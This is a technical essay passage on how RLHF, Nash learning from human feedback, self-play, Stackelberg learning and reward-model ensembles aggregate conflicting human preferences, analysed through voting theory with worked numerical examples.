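RLHF works well in practice, which is puzzling if it can reject an option that beats every other. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, based on how the data is collected. Getting a second person to label each pair of responses would double the cost, so developers usually collect only one label per pair. The recorded share of people who prefer one response to the other is then either 0% or 100%, so a response's Borda score depends only on how many comparisons it wins.

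Suppose every pair of responses to a prompt has exactly one label. If one response wins all its comparisons, it has more wins than any other, so it gets the highest score. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the scores reproduce that ranking. Xiao and colleagues conclude that reward learning respects majorities when each pair has one label, even though labels from different people can form cycles. If the labels form a cycle of three, all three responses get the same score.

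The condition is fairly realistic, but I think the conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The scores follow the labels, and the "majority" for each pair is one person's choice, which often differs from the population's majority. In the previous section's population of 60% ABC and 40% BCA, A beats both other options. If a different random person labels each pair, A wins both of its comparisons only 36% of the time. B comes first 40% of the time, and the labels form a cycle the other 24%.

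In some datasets, one person ranks all the responses to a prompt, so the labels for that prompt can't form a cycle. Xiao and colleagues cite a description by OpenAI in which each labeller ranked between four and nine responses. But the scores that best fit these labels reproduce one labeller's ranking, which amounts to a random dictatorship for each prompt.

A reward model also has to generalise. If thousands of similar prompts have one label each, a model that treats them alike will fit scores to all the labels together. The shares are then no longer 0% or 100%, and the scores again rank responses by Borda count. A simpler explanation for RLHF's success may be that people agree about many of the tasks developers use it for. When nearly everybody prefers the same response, most voting rules choose it.

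Xiao and colleagues call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", since it results from saving money on labels. When developers collect several labels per pair, Xiao and colleagues recommend replacing them with a single majority label before fitting the scores. This turns the Borda count into Copeland's rule, so a Condorcet winner always comes first. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers already do this. The guarantee again assumes that the reward model can give each response any score. A linear model trained on majority labels can still reverse a unanimous preference.

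In the running example, Copeland's rule gives a three-way tie, so all three scores are equal. The trained model then keeps whatever preference among A, B and C the base model already had.

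## Training on pairwise preferences without a reward score

A reward model can't represent a cycle because it gives each response a single score, regardless of which response it is compared with. A *preference model* takes a prompt and two responses, and returns the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers the first response to the second. In the running example (40% ABC, 35% BCA and 25% CAB), it should return 65% for A over B, 75% for B over C and 60% for C over A. These probabilities don't have to fit a ranking.

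*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) trains a language model on people's comparisons in a single step, without a separate reward model, but its loss still assumes the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a score. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) show in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that DPO is equivalent to RLHF in the setting they analyse.

### Learning to compare

Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model that can already compare two answers, then training it on human comparisons. The loss for each comparison is the negative log of the probability the model gave to the answer the person chose. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the loss is lowest when every predicted probability equals the true share of people who prefer that answer to the other.

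This is true however developers sample the pairs. If they sample fewer C responses, the best prediction for A against B is still 65%, whereas with a reward model the same change can move A ahead of B. Sampling still affects which predictions are accurate when data is limited.

Preference models can take a lot of compute to run. Comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 runs, while scoring the responses with a reward model takes only 100.

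### Representing a cycle with arrows

Embedding models avoid this cost by giving each response a list of numbers and calculating every comparison from the lists. An early example is the *blade-chest model*, which Chen and Joachims proposed in 2016 for predicting games and matches. Each player has a "blade" vector for attack and a "chest" vector for defence, and the score of player i against player j is

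blade(i) · chest(j) − blade(j) · chest(i).

Swapping the players reverses the sign. *A Generalized Model for Multidimensional Intransitivity* (2024) develops a more general embedding for the same kind of data.

The *General Preference Model*, which Zhang and colleagues propose in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, applies this idea to language model responses. Each response i has a vector v(i) of 2k numbers, and the score of i against j is

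s(i, j) = v(i)ᵀ R v(j).

R is a fixed matrix with k copies of the block [0, −1; 1, 0] along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. It is *skew-symmetric*, so s(j, i) = −s(i, j). The logistic function turns the score into a probability, σ(s(i, j)), so the probabilities for the two orders add up to 1.

With one block, each response is a pair of numbers (x, y), and the score for i over j is y(i)·x(j) − x(i)·y(j). If we draw the pairs as arrows, the score equals the product of the two arrows' lengths and the sine of the clockwise angle from i to j. Each arrow therefore beats those less than half a turn clockwise from it. We can reproduce the running example by pointing A, B and C at 12, 4 and 8 on a clock face, with lengths of 0.51, 1.39 and 0.91. The scores are about 0.62 for A over B, 1.10 for B over C and 0.41 for C over A, which give the required 65%, 75% and 60%.

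The model can also represent ordinary reward scores. If x is 1 for every response, the score is y(i) − y(j), as in the Bradley-Terry model. With enough blocks, the model can match any table of scores. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) expresses such a table as a sum of separate two-dimensional cycles, one per block, so n responses require at most n/2 blocks. In the version that *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, every vector has length 1 and the prompt determines each block's weight.

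This flexibility has a disadvantage, because the model doesn't enforce the triangle inequalities. Three long arrows can represent a loop with a 90% majority at every step, which no population of people with rankings can produce. Fitting errors can therefore create cycles stronger than any that could exist in such a population.

### The Nash objective

A preference model doesn't determine which response to give when the majorities form a cycle. In *Nash learning from human feedback*, or NLHF, developers look for a policy that no other policy beats. Let P(π over π′) be the probability that a random person prefers a response drawn from policy π to one drawn from policy π′. Munos and colleagues choose the policy π that solves

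max over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′).

This is a game between two policies whose payoffs always add up to 1. For a single prompt, it is the game that defines a maximal lottery, because the majority margin is 2P − 1. An equilibrium policy therefore always exists, and it wins at least half the time against any opponent.

In the running example, the equilibrium policy gives A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. Pásztor and colleagues give a formula for populations with only these three rankings, each held by less than half of the people. The probability of each response is 1 minus twice the share of people who rank it second. B gets 20% because 40% of people rank it second.

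Munos and colleagues argue that NLHF reflects diverse preferences better than RLHF does. In their example, three types of people are almost equally common. A slight change in the mix can switch RLHF from always giving one response to always giving another, while the NLHF policy still gives each of the three responses about a third of the time. But the NLHF policy can also change suddenly. Suppose support for C over A in the running example falls from 60% towards 50%, with the other two shares fixed. The policy approaches giving A 62.5% of the time and C 37.5%, but as soon as a majority prefers A to C, it always gives A.

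Liu and colleagues describe NLHF as a way of preserving minority preferences. They prove that, if there are no ties, it mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner (a response that beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote), and that it then mixes at least three. So if 51% of people rank the same response first, NLHF always gives that response, whatever the other 49% prefer.

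### The Nash-MD update

A language model has too many possible responses for anyone to solve the game directly. Munos and colleagues therefore improve the policy in steps, with a penalty for leaving a *reference policy* μ, which is usually the model they started from. They measure the distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(π, μ), which is the average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses y drawn from π. The payoff becomes

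P(π over π′) − τ·KL(π, μ) + τ·KL(π′, μ),

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. One reason for the penalty is that the preference model may be less accurate for responses unlike those in its training data. Another is that developers may already know that the reference policy is safe. The penalty also guarantees that there is only one equilibrium.

Each step of their algorithm, *Nash-MD*, has a step size η and works as follows:

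1. Form an opponent by mixing the current policy with the reference. The opponent's probability for each response is proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) · μ(y)^(ητ).
2. For each response y, find its probability of beating a response from the opponent.
3. Multiply the opponent's probability for y by e^(η × this win probability), and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1. This is the new policy.

Suppose that in the running example η is 1, and the policy and the reference both start with a probability of one third on each of A, B and C. The win probabilities are 0.517 for A, 0.533 for B and 0.450 for C, so the first step gives 33.9% A, 34.4% B and 31.7% C. B gains most at first, as in the urn process described earlier. The reference has a similar role to mutation in that process, where mutation kept the mix from circling forever.

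Munos and colleagues prove that, with a suitable schedule of decreasing step sizes, the divergence between the equilibrium and the policy after T steps is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the latest policy. With many older methods, only the average of all past policies converges, and using that average would mean storing many copies of a language model. But the guarantee is weak when the penalty weight τ is small. Guaranteeing a divergence below 0.1 takes 8,000 steps if τ is 0.1, and 800,000 if τ is 0.01.

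The theorem assumes that we can adjust the probability of each response separately. The practical version, Nash-MD-PG, draws one response from the current policy and another from the opponent. It then makes the first response more likely if its chance of winning under the preference model, minus the penalty, is above 50%.

### The summarisation experiment

Munos and colleagues tested this method on summarising posts from the TL;DR dataset. They varied the weight of the reference policy in the opponent from 0 (pure self-play) to 1 (always playing against the reference). Another language model, PaLM 2 Large, then judged pairs of summaries.

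| Weight of reference in opponent | Wins against RLHF | Wins against reference |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.9% | 98.3% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% | 98.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 98.7% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 98.5% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 98.2% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 96.5% |
| 1 | 14.8% | 94.3% |

The policy with a weight of 0.125 beat all 13 others in the experiment, including RLHF and the reference. Training only against the reference gave the worst results, even in comparisons with the reference itself. RLHF beat the reference 99.0% of the time, more often than any NLHF policy did, but still lost to the 0.125 policy, so a win rate against one weak opponent is poor evidence of how a policy will do against others.

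This is modest evidence for NLHF. Four of the eight weights produced policies that lost to RLHF, and a fifth produced one that won only 50.1% of the time. Munos and colleagues also caution that a fair comparison is difficult because the two methods rely on different learned models. The experiment wasn't designed to test cycles, but the results do contain one, with narrow margins. RLHF beats self-play (51.1%), self-play beats the policy with a weight of 0.5 (50.1%), and that policy beats RLHF (50.1%).

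### Self-play and the three-colour experiments

In 2024, Swamy and colleagues proposed a simpler method called *self-play preference optimisation* (SPO). It draws several responses from the current policy, compares them with each other, and rewards each one by the share of comparisons it wins. Suppose ten draws in the running example produce eight As, one B and one C. Counting comparisons between identical responses as ties, C wins 56% of its comparisons, A 51% and B 39%, so training makes C more likely. With five As, two Bs and three Cs, which are the proportions of the maximal lottery, each response wins exactly half of its comparisons, so the rewards are equal and training doesn't favour any of them.

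*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) compared SPO with RLHF by training Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, to name a favourite colour. The experiment used 2,048 simulated comparisons for each population.

| Population | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| Two people rank red, green, blue; three rank blue, red, green | red | blue |
| The same people, with green removed | blue | blue |
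| Three equal groups whose majorities form a cycle | green | about a third each |

In the first population, most people rank blue first, but red wins the Borda count by 7 points to 6. RLHF follows the Borda count, so its choice between red and blue depends on whether green is available. In the cyclic population, the three colours have equal Borda scores. RLHF settled on green, a choice Maura-Rivero and colleagues regard as arbitrary.

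The results match the theory, but the cyclic test is easy to pass, because random dictatorship would also give equal thirds, as would ignoring people's preferences. The running example would be a better test, since a maximal lottery gives 50%, 20% and 30%, while random dictatorship gives 40%, 35% and 25%.

Maura-Rivero and colleagues also say that removing green shows that SPO is independent of irrelevant alternatives. But blue wins with or without green because it is the Condorcet winner in both cases. In a cycle, removing one option can greatly change the probabilities of the others. If C is removed from the running example, A's probability rises from 50% to 100% and B's falls from 20% to zero, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

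### A second policy that revises the first answer

Pásztor and colleagues propose *Stackelberg learning*, in which two policies act in turn. The Leader gives an answer, then the Follower sees it and tries to give one that people would prefer. Training makes the Leader's answers as hard to beat as possible.

Without a penalty, neither policy needs to randomise. In the running example, the Follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. Against these replies, A wins 40% of the time, B 35% and C 25%, so the Leader gives A. In general, the Leader chooses the response whose worst defeat is smallest.

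Pásztor and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on prompts from a dataset of 11,826 human-annotated dialogues. The same model produced both the Leader's and the Follower's answers, with the instruction "Improve the previous answer!" used for the Follower. In comparisons judged by a preference model, the Leader's answers beat Nash-MD's 50.3% of the time, which is practically a tie, while the Follower's beat Nash-MD's 59.4% of the time. The Follower's answers also beat the Leader's 60.5% of the time.

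A revision can beat the previous answer without being an overall improvement. In the running example, 60% of people prefer C to A, but C has the lowest Borda score of the three, and two more revisions lead back to A. The Follower's results against other models are better evidence of progress. Its revisions beat the original answers of the untrained model 80% of the time, an RLHF model 67% of the time and Nash-MD 60% of the time. When Nash-MD revised its own answers, the judge preferred the revision only 49% of the time, so the Follower's gains don't come simply from having a second attempt.

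In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which approximates human judgements, rose from 8.8% before training to 35.0% for the Leader and 44.6% for the Follower. But the Follower became worse at following checkable instructions, scoring 61.9% on a test of this skill, compared with 67.5% for the original model and 71.7% for the Leader.

### How much benefit a method can lose

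A policy can win comparisons without benefiting people the most, because a comparison doesn't show how much someone cares. Gölz and colleagues measure the possible loss by *distortion*. For a given population, they divide the highest average benefit any policy could achieve by the average benefit of the policy a method produces. The method's distortion is the largest value of this ratio over all populations, so 1 is perfect and 5 means the method can achieve as little as a fifth of the possible benefit.

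Gölz and colleagues assume a single prompt, unlimited comparisons and a policy that can assign any probabilities to the responses. They also assume that each person gets a benefit between 0 and 1 from each response, and answers comparisons according to their own Bradley-Terry model. A person prefers x to y with probability σ(k·(u(x) − u(y))), where u is their benefit and k sets how reliably people pick the response that benefits them more. If k is 10, someone who gets a benefit of 1 from x and 0 from y almost always picks x, but someone who gets only 0.02 more from x than from y picks x 55% of the time.

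Suppose 9% of people gain 1 from x and nothing from y, while the other 91% gain 0.02 from y and nothing from x. With k = 10, y wins just over half of the comparisons. Without a penalty, RLHF and NLHF therefore both always give y, although the average benefit of x is 0.09 and that of y is only 0.018, a ratio of nearly five, or about k/2. Choosing at random would raise the average benefit if there were only these two responses, but would hardly raise it if x were one of hundreds and the rest were like y.

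| Method | No limit on distance from reference | Limited distance from reference |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | at least about k, at most of order k² | at least exponential in k, or unbounded |
| NLHF | about k/2 | about k/2 |
| Any method with one comparison per person | at least about k/2 | at least about k/2 |

These bounds apply when k is large. If training limits how far a policy can move from the reference policy, distortion is measured against the best policy within that limit. RLHF's distortion is unbounded if developers don't choose the two responses in each pair independently. NLHF has the best possible guarantee when each person answers only one question, whichever reference policy developers use.

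But these are worst cases, and they don't show that NLHF gives people more benefit than RLHF in a typical population. The guarantee also disappears as k grows. The extreme case is a person who always answers according to a fixed ranking. In the first section's table of nine scores, raising one person's score for y1 from 9 to 90 leaves the maximal lottery at equal thirds. The average benefit is then 14, whereas always choosing y1 would give 32.

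### What the penalty changes

With a penalty, the equilibrium probability of each response y is proportional to μ(y)·e^(w(y)/τ), where w(y) is the probability that y beats a response from the equilibrium policy. In the running example, this gives:

| Reference (A / B / C) | τ | Equilibrium (A / B / C) |
|---|---|---|
| equal thirds | 0.01 | 51% / 21% / 28% |
| equal thirds | 0.1 | 44% / 32% / 24% |
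| 10% / 10% / 80% | 0.1 | 14% / 37% / 49% |

The policy in the last row can now be beaten, since always giving B would win 60% of comparisons against it. In general, another policy π can win at most 1/2 + τ·KL(π, μ) of the time. If π always gives a single response y, KL(π, μ) is log(1/μ(y)). A long response can easily have a probability below e^(−50) under the reference, and with τ at 0.01 the limit is then 100%, which rules nothing out. A policy that spreads its probability over many phrasings of the same answer has a much smaller divergence, so the limit is more useful for kinds of answer than for exact wordings.

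The reference matters even more when several models influence each other. In *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks*, Vojnović (2026) studies agents that each train on their own preference data while observing the others' policies. Each agent has a reference policy to stay close to and a *challenger* policy to compete against. Either can be fixed or an average of the policies the agent observes.

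In one example, a central agent with a quarter of the influence values y0 at 6 and y1 at 0. Two other agents share the remaining influence, and each values y0 at 0 and y1 at 1. If the agents average their references but keep fixed challengers, the sizes of these values matter. Weighted by influence, y0 gets 1.5 and y1 gets 0.75, so all three agents settle on y0. If they average their challengers too, only the probabilities of winning matter. The central agent's preference can then add at most 0.5 to an even split, however strong it is, and all three settle on y1.

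If each agent keeps its own reference and only the challengers are averages, as in a network version of NLHF, the agents can settle on different policies. Vojnović proves that any weighted average of these policies is an approximate maximal lottery for the agents' preferences weighted the same way, so the process doesn't select any particular weighting of the agents. When the references and challengers are both averages, the group's policy is close to a maximal lottery only after averaging over many rounds.

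### Noise and near-copies

In practice, developers have to estimate the pairwise shares. Liu and colleagues mention a later paper by Shi and colleagues (2025) on whether such methods still choose from the Smith set when the preference table is noisy. The Smith set depends only on which option the majority prefers in each pair, so if the estimates get every winner right, a maximal lottery for the estimated table chooses only from the true Smith set. Errors in the sizes of the majorities then change only the probabilities within that set. But a small error can reverse a close majority. If 51% of people prefer A to B and the estimate is 49%, NLHF without a penalty can give B every time, although A is the Condorcet winner.

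Near-copies cause a similar problem. Halpern and colleagues point out that maximal lotteries are robust to exact copies of a response but not to approximate ones, however close they are. If everybody slightly prefers a new version of A to the original, the new version takes all of A's probability. That may be harmless, since people still get nearly the same answer. But suppose A and B are the only responses and exactly half of people prefer each, so any mix of the two is a maximal lottery. Adding a near-copy of B that 50.1% of people prefer to A is enough to remove A completely.

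### One draw for one person

Even an exact maximal lottery doesn't adapt to the person who receives the response. In the running example, a draw from the lottery gives people their favourite 34.5% of the time and their least favourite equally often. Always giving A would raise the share of people who get their favourite to 40%, with 35% getting their least favourite. Always giving B would cut the share who get their least favourite to 25%, with 35% getting their favourite.

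A person who can reject an answer and ask for another has a better chance. Pásztor and colleagues make this point for three equal groups. For the running example, the chance of having seen one's favourite is:

| Answers seen | Independent draws from the lottery | Leader, then repeated revisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 40% |
| 2 | 55% | 65% |
| 3 | 69% | 100% |

The revisions do better because they go through A, C and B without repeats, while independent draws can produce the same answer several times. Neither method uses information about the person, so someone who ranks BCA always gets their favourite last from the revisions. A system given a person's ranking could produce their favourite first.

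## Inferring the mix of people from pooled comparisons

A system that knows someone ranks BCA can give them B. But many datasets record only that somebody preferred one response to another, not who it was, and often each person answered a single question. Such data can reveal only the pairwise table. Different mixes of people can produce the same table, so no method can always recover the true mix from it. A method can still find a mix that fits, or put bounds on how large each group could be. Asking each person for slightly more information removes much of the ambiguity.

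### Reward models that vote like the population

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) replaces the single reward model with a weighted set of reward models, called an ensemble. Let p* be the share of people who prefer one response to another, and let p̂ be the share of models, by weight, that score it higher. The ensemble is *ε-pairwise calibrated* if (p̂ − p*)² is at most ε on average, over prompts and over pairs of responses drawn from the base model.

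Every model in the ensemble is transitive, but together they can reproduce a cycle for the same reason that people can. In the running example (40% ABC, 35% BCA and 25% CAB), an ensemble of three models with those rankings and weights has no error. The best single model ranks ABC and has an average squared error of 0.18.

An ensemble doesn't need a model for every person. Suppose we pick k people at random and give their rankings equal weight. If a share p of the population prefers one response to another, the expected squared error for that pair is p(1 − p)/k, which is at most 1/(4k). The same bound holds for the average over all pairs, so at least one choice of k people must meet it. 25 models can therefore achieve a mean squared error of 0.01, or a typical miss of 10 percentage points, however many people and responses there are. Halving the miss takes four times as many models.

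This shows that a small ensemble exists but not how to find one, since we can't pick people whose rankings we have never seen. Halpern and colleagues prove that finding a perfectly calibrated ensemble is NP-hard, even for one prompt when every pairwise share is known. A fast method could also test whether a table of pairwise shares belongs to the linear ordering polytope, which is itself an NP-hard problem.

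They also prove that removing outliers, meaning models that disagree with the population far more often than the best model does, needn't damage calibration much. The theorem guarantees little when the population is divided. In the running example, even the best model disagrees with a random person on 40% of pairs. An outlier must disagree more than β times as often, and the theorem's bound on the error is useful only for β well above 2. If β is 2.5 or more, no model can be an outlier, because it would have to disagree on more than 100% of pairs.

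Once developers have an ensemble, they can train a language model on each reward model. They can then show a user every model's answer, pick the model that fits the user's stated preference, or choose a model at random in proportion to its weight. In the running example, this random choice is the same as random dictatorship.

In other populations, the answers depend on which calibrated ensemble training finds. For example, when every pair splits evenly, an ensemble of the rankings ABC and CBA never gives B as the answer, while an equally accurate ensemble of BAC and CAB gives B half the time.

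### Training the ensemble

Halpern and colleagues build their ensembles one model at a time:

1. Train a reward model to predict the share of annotators who preferred each response, instead of a single majority label.
2. For each pair, subtract the ensemble's current share from the annotators' share, and train a new reward model to predict the remainder.
3. Add the new model, choose new weights for all the models to minimise the squared error, and repeat from step 2.

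This is a heuristic, and it can get stuck. With unlimited data on the running example and independently adjustable scores for the responses, the first model ranks the responses BAC, as in ordinary reward learning. The second ranks them CAB, the reverse. The best weights are then one half each, so the ensemble predicts 50% for every pair. The remainders are now proportional to the original margins, so the third model ranks BAC again and the predictions stay at 50%. Adding a model that ranks ABC would reduce the error, but fitting scores to the remainders doesn't find it. Real reward models share parameters across thousands of prompts, so they may not get stuck in this way.

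Halpern and colleagues trained ensembles of eight models, each starting from Llama-3-8B, on four datasets with several labels per pair. They compared the ensembles' error with the lowest error possible for a single model that votes for one response in each pair. On held-out prompts, ensembles of two to four models had errors below this minimum on all four datasets, and the gains tapered off at around six models. The models in each ensemble also ranked new responses differently from one another.

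That benchmark is easy to beat when people disagree a lot. If a share m of annotators is in the majority on a pair, a single model's squared error is at least (1 − m)², while always predicting 50% gives (m − 1/2)². The first minus the second, averaged over all pairs, is 0.75 minus the average of m. Always predicting 50% therefore beats every single model when the average majority is below 75%. The average majority is 63% in the MultiPref dataset and 74% in HelpSteer2, so two models that disagree about everything would beat the benchmark on both. The results on PersonalLLM (76%) and the TL;DR summaries (84%) are stronger evidence, although PersonalLLM's preferences come from model-based scores instead of people.

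The size of the measured error is also hard to interpret, because a few annotators give only a rough estimate of the true share. With four annotators and a true share of 65%, even a perfect ensemble has an average measured error of 0.057. This extra error is the same for every ensemble, so it doesn't affect which one is best.

### Fitting a few rankings to a table

Aledo, Domínguez and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering latent consensus in heterogeneous populations*, look for a small number of groups that explain a pairwise table. In their *Mixture Linear Ordering Problem*, the analyst sets a maximum number of groups. A solver then chooses each group's ranking and its size ω to minimise

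Σ |c(r, s) − Σ ω(i)·x(i, r, s)|.

Here c(r, s) is the actual share of people who prefer r to s, and x(i, r, s) is 1 if group i ranks r above s and 0 otherwise. The outer sum covers all pairs of options, and the inner sum covers all groups. With a single group, the answer is the ranking that Kemeny's rule chooses.

In their three-option example, 70% of people prefer A to B, 80% prefer A to C and 40% prefer B to C.

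| Groups allowed | Best fit | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% ACB | 0.9 |
| 2 | 70% ACB, 30% BCA | 0.2 |
| 3 | 40% ABC, 40% ACB, 20% CBA | 0.1 |
| 4 | 60% ACB, 20% BCA, 10% BAC, 10% ABC | 0 |

The groups change a lot from row to row. A fifth of people have the ranking CBA in the three-group fit, but nobody does in the four-group fit. Even the perfect fit isn't unique. A population with 40% ACB, 30% ABC, 20% CBA and 10% BAC would produce the same pooled comparisons, and 20% of its members like C best, whereas nobody does in the four-group fit.

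In the running example, fitting three groups recovers the true mix exactly, because only one mix fits that table. If the analyst allows only two groups, the best fit is 65% ABC and 35% CBA, although nobody in the population ranks the options CBA. So a group in a good fit may not match any real people.

With n options, n(n − 1)/2 + 1 groups are always enough for the best possible fit (4 groups for three options, 67 for twelve). If that fit still has some error, no mix of rankings can produce the table. Aledo and colleagues give an example in which 70% prefer B to A, 90% prefer A to C and 80% prefer C to B. These shares add up to 2.4, above the limit of 2 for a loop of three, so the total error can't fall below 0.4. In real data, sampling error could also make a perfect fit impossible.

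They tested the method on 12 options by generating 1,000 rankings around two, three or four central ones. Each ranking differed from its group's central ranking on at most 10% of pairs, rounded up. When there were two groups and the solver looked for two, it recovered their sizes correctly every time. It did worse with more groups and more noise. In one case with four equal groups, its estimates were 32%, 25%, 25% and 17% when it reached its four-hour time limit.

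Allowing more groups never makes the fit worse, so a good fit doesn't show how many groups there are. The analyst has to look for the point where the error stops falling sharply. In one two-group case, the total error fell from 12.1 with one group to 0.9 with two, then only to 0.6 with three. That point may be much harder to see if people don't cluster around a few rankings.

### Limiting the size of each group

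A policy can also allow for every possible mix instead of relying on one. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, group people by their favourite option. Everybody who ranks A first prefers A to each alternative, so this group can't be larger than the smallest share A gets in any comparison. Call this limit u(A). Kim and colleagues give each option a probability proportional to its limit:

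π(y) = u(y) / Σ u(z).

| Option | Limit, running example | Policy | Limit, 70/80/40 table | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 40% | 70% | 58% |
| B | 35% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| C | 25% | 25% | 20% | 17% |

In the running example, the limits add up to 100%, so each group must be exactly as large as its limit. The policy is then the same as random dictatorship, even though nobody has seen a full ranking. In the other table, from Aledo and colleagues, the limits add up to 120%. The policy always gives an option at least its group's share divided by the total of the limits, which anyone can calculate from the table. Here, every option gets at least 83% of its group's share.

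Kim and colleagues prove that their policy satisfies four axioms:

- *Monotonicity*: an option never loses probability by moving up in people's rankings.
- *Pareto efficiency*: if everybody prefers X to Y, Y's limit is zero, so the policy never chooses it.
- *Population-proportional alignment*: each option's probability is at least a fraction α of the share of people who rank it first. The fraction can depend on the population but is never zero.
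- *Population-bounded manipulability*: a group that makes up a share w of the population can't raise its favourite's probability above (w + 1)/2 by lying.

Maximal lotteries satisfy only the second of these. In the earlier example where 5% of people switch from BAC to ABC, Kim and colleagues' policy raises A's probability from 43% to 45%, whereas the maximal lottery lowers it. The policy also has a tighter limit on lying, so A's supporters can't gain by lying in the running example, though they can under the Borda count.

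A proportional policy cannot always choose the Condorcet winner. If 51% of people prefer X to Y, it must sometimes choose Y. Kim and colleagues allow a compromise by multiplying each limit by e^(βu). As β increases, the policy concentrates on the option whose worst defeat is smallest. That option is the Condorcet winner if there is one, and it is A in the running example.

The guarantee weakens as the number of options grows. With M options, no method that uses only the pairwise table can guarantee a fraction above 2/M for every population, which is 2% for 100 options. Near-copies of an option also distort the policy. Suppose we add a copy of A to the running example, and half of each group prefers the copy to the original. Each version then has a limit of 40%, and the policy gives them a combined probability of 57%, although only 40% of people rank one of them first.

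Kim and colleagues tested the policy on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. It beat a randomly chosen film 60% of the time, compared with 78% for RLHF and 77% for NLHF. But on average over 50 trials, it gave every film a probability of at least 49% of the share of people who ranked it first, while this minimum was zero for the other two methods. In a language model trained to name a favourite from ten colours, the minimum was only 9%, compared with zero for DPO, and the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. On a larger dataset with preferences simulated by GPT-4.1, the policy scored 50% compared with DPO's 38% for styles of answer, but only 14% compared with 13% for levels of expertise.

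### Why pooled comparisons can't show the average benefit

Even if we knew each group's size, we wouldn't know how strongly its members prefer one response to another. People's mistakes might seem to help us estimate this, since someone with a strong preference rarely picks the response that benefits them less. Suppose each person follows a Bradley-Terry model, so the probability that they choose X over Y is σ(d), where σ is the logistic function and d is how much more X benefits them than Y does.

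Suppose 20% of people choose X over Y 90% of the time and the other 80% choose X 40% of the time. X then wins exactly half of the pooled comparisons. The benefit gaps are 2.20 for the first group and −0.41 for the second, so X is better by 0.115 on average. If we swap X and Y, Y is better by the same amount, but the pooled share is still 50%, as it would be if everybody were indifferent. We can't distinguish these three populations from pooled comparisons of X and Y, however many we collect.

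Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that this happens whenever the probability of choosing X isn't a straight-line function of the gap. If it were, we could calculate the average gap from the average probability, but with a curve such as σ, a very strong preference changes the probability only a little more than a fairly strong one.

### Two answers each, or a choice of three

Two answers from the same person contain information that pooled answers lack. Suppose half of a population chooses X over Y 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, while everybody in a second population chooses each half the time. X is chosen 50% of the time in both populations. But if each person answers the question twice, independently, the two answers match 82% of the time in the first population and 50% in the second.

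When people follow fixed rankings of three options, two different comparisons from each person are enough to identify the share of people who hold each ranking. For example, the share who prefer A to B and B to C is the share who rank ABC. Two comparisons identify each of the other five rankings in the same way. Different people can answer different pairs of questions, as long as the data shows which two answers came from the same person.

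Larger sets of responses require more assumptions. The survey describes work by Chidambaram and colleagues and by Ge and colleagues in which each person values a response by a weighted sum of its features. Chidambaram and colleagues assume that people's answers follow a Bradley-Terry model, while Ge and colleagues assume that the answers contain no errors. One comparison per person doesn't show which of two responses is better for objectives that favour equal benefits. Two comparisons per person identify how the different types of people are distributed, under what the survey calls mild structural conditions. This is possible because a person's weights apply to every response, so their answer about one pair is informative about others.

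One can also ask people for their favourite of three responses. If there are only three options, pooled favourites and pooled pairwise shares identify the mix even when nobody answers twice. Anyone who prefers A to B but doesn't pick A as their favourite must rank CAB. In the running example, 65% of people prefer A to B and 40% pick A as their favourite, so 25% rank CAB.

This doesn't extend to four options without further assumptions, because the earlier population of ABCD and BADC produces the same favourites as the one of ABDC and BACD. According to the survey, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues show that best-of-three questions essentially completely identify a model where people have hidden utilities, under appropriate structural conditions. Those conditions presumably exclude populations like these two. Asking each person to compare A with B and C with D would tell them apart.

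### Training for the average benefit

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) examines how a language model could use this extra information without a separate reward model. It divides people into *user types*, each with its own reward function, and aims for a single policy that maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

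Shirali and colleagues choose the average because comparisons can't reveal where each type's reward scale starts. Adding 10 points to all of one type's rewards changes none of its choices. It also leaves the order of the average rewards unchanged, but it can change which response has the highest minimum or the highest product of rewards. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum avoids this problem. Researchers who want to maximise the minimum or the product therefore have to assume where each scale starts, even if they know every type's choices perfectly.

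DPO treats the pooled share as if it were σ of the average gap. With two answers from each person, Shirali and colleagues can estimate how much the gaps vary between people and partly correct for this. In a simulation with three user types, DPO favoured a compromise between them, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average reward. But the correction doesn't help with the even split between X and Y above, because the variance measures how much people's gaps differ, not which side has the stronger preferences.

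Getting the average exactly right takes more data. Suppose one person of each type labels every pair, all types are equally common, and their answers follow Bradley-Terry models. Shirali and colleagues show that training only on the pairs on which everyone agrees then leads to the correct policy, given enough data. With two types, both choose X with probability σ(d₁)σ(d₂) and both choose Y with probability σ(−d₁)σ(−d₂). Dividing the first by the second gives e^(d₁ + d₂). The logarithm of this ratio is the sum of the gaps, and half of that is their average.

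This method discards most of the data. In the earlier example, one of five types chooses X 90% of the time and the other four choose it 40% of the time. All five agree on only 3.6% of occasions. When they agree, they choose X 64% of the time, so the odds are 1.78. The logarithm of the odds is 0.575, and dividing by five gives the true average gap of 0.115. If people never make errors, the method can fail completely. In the running example, there would be no data to train on because there is no pair on which all three types agree.

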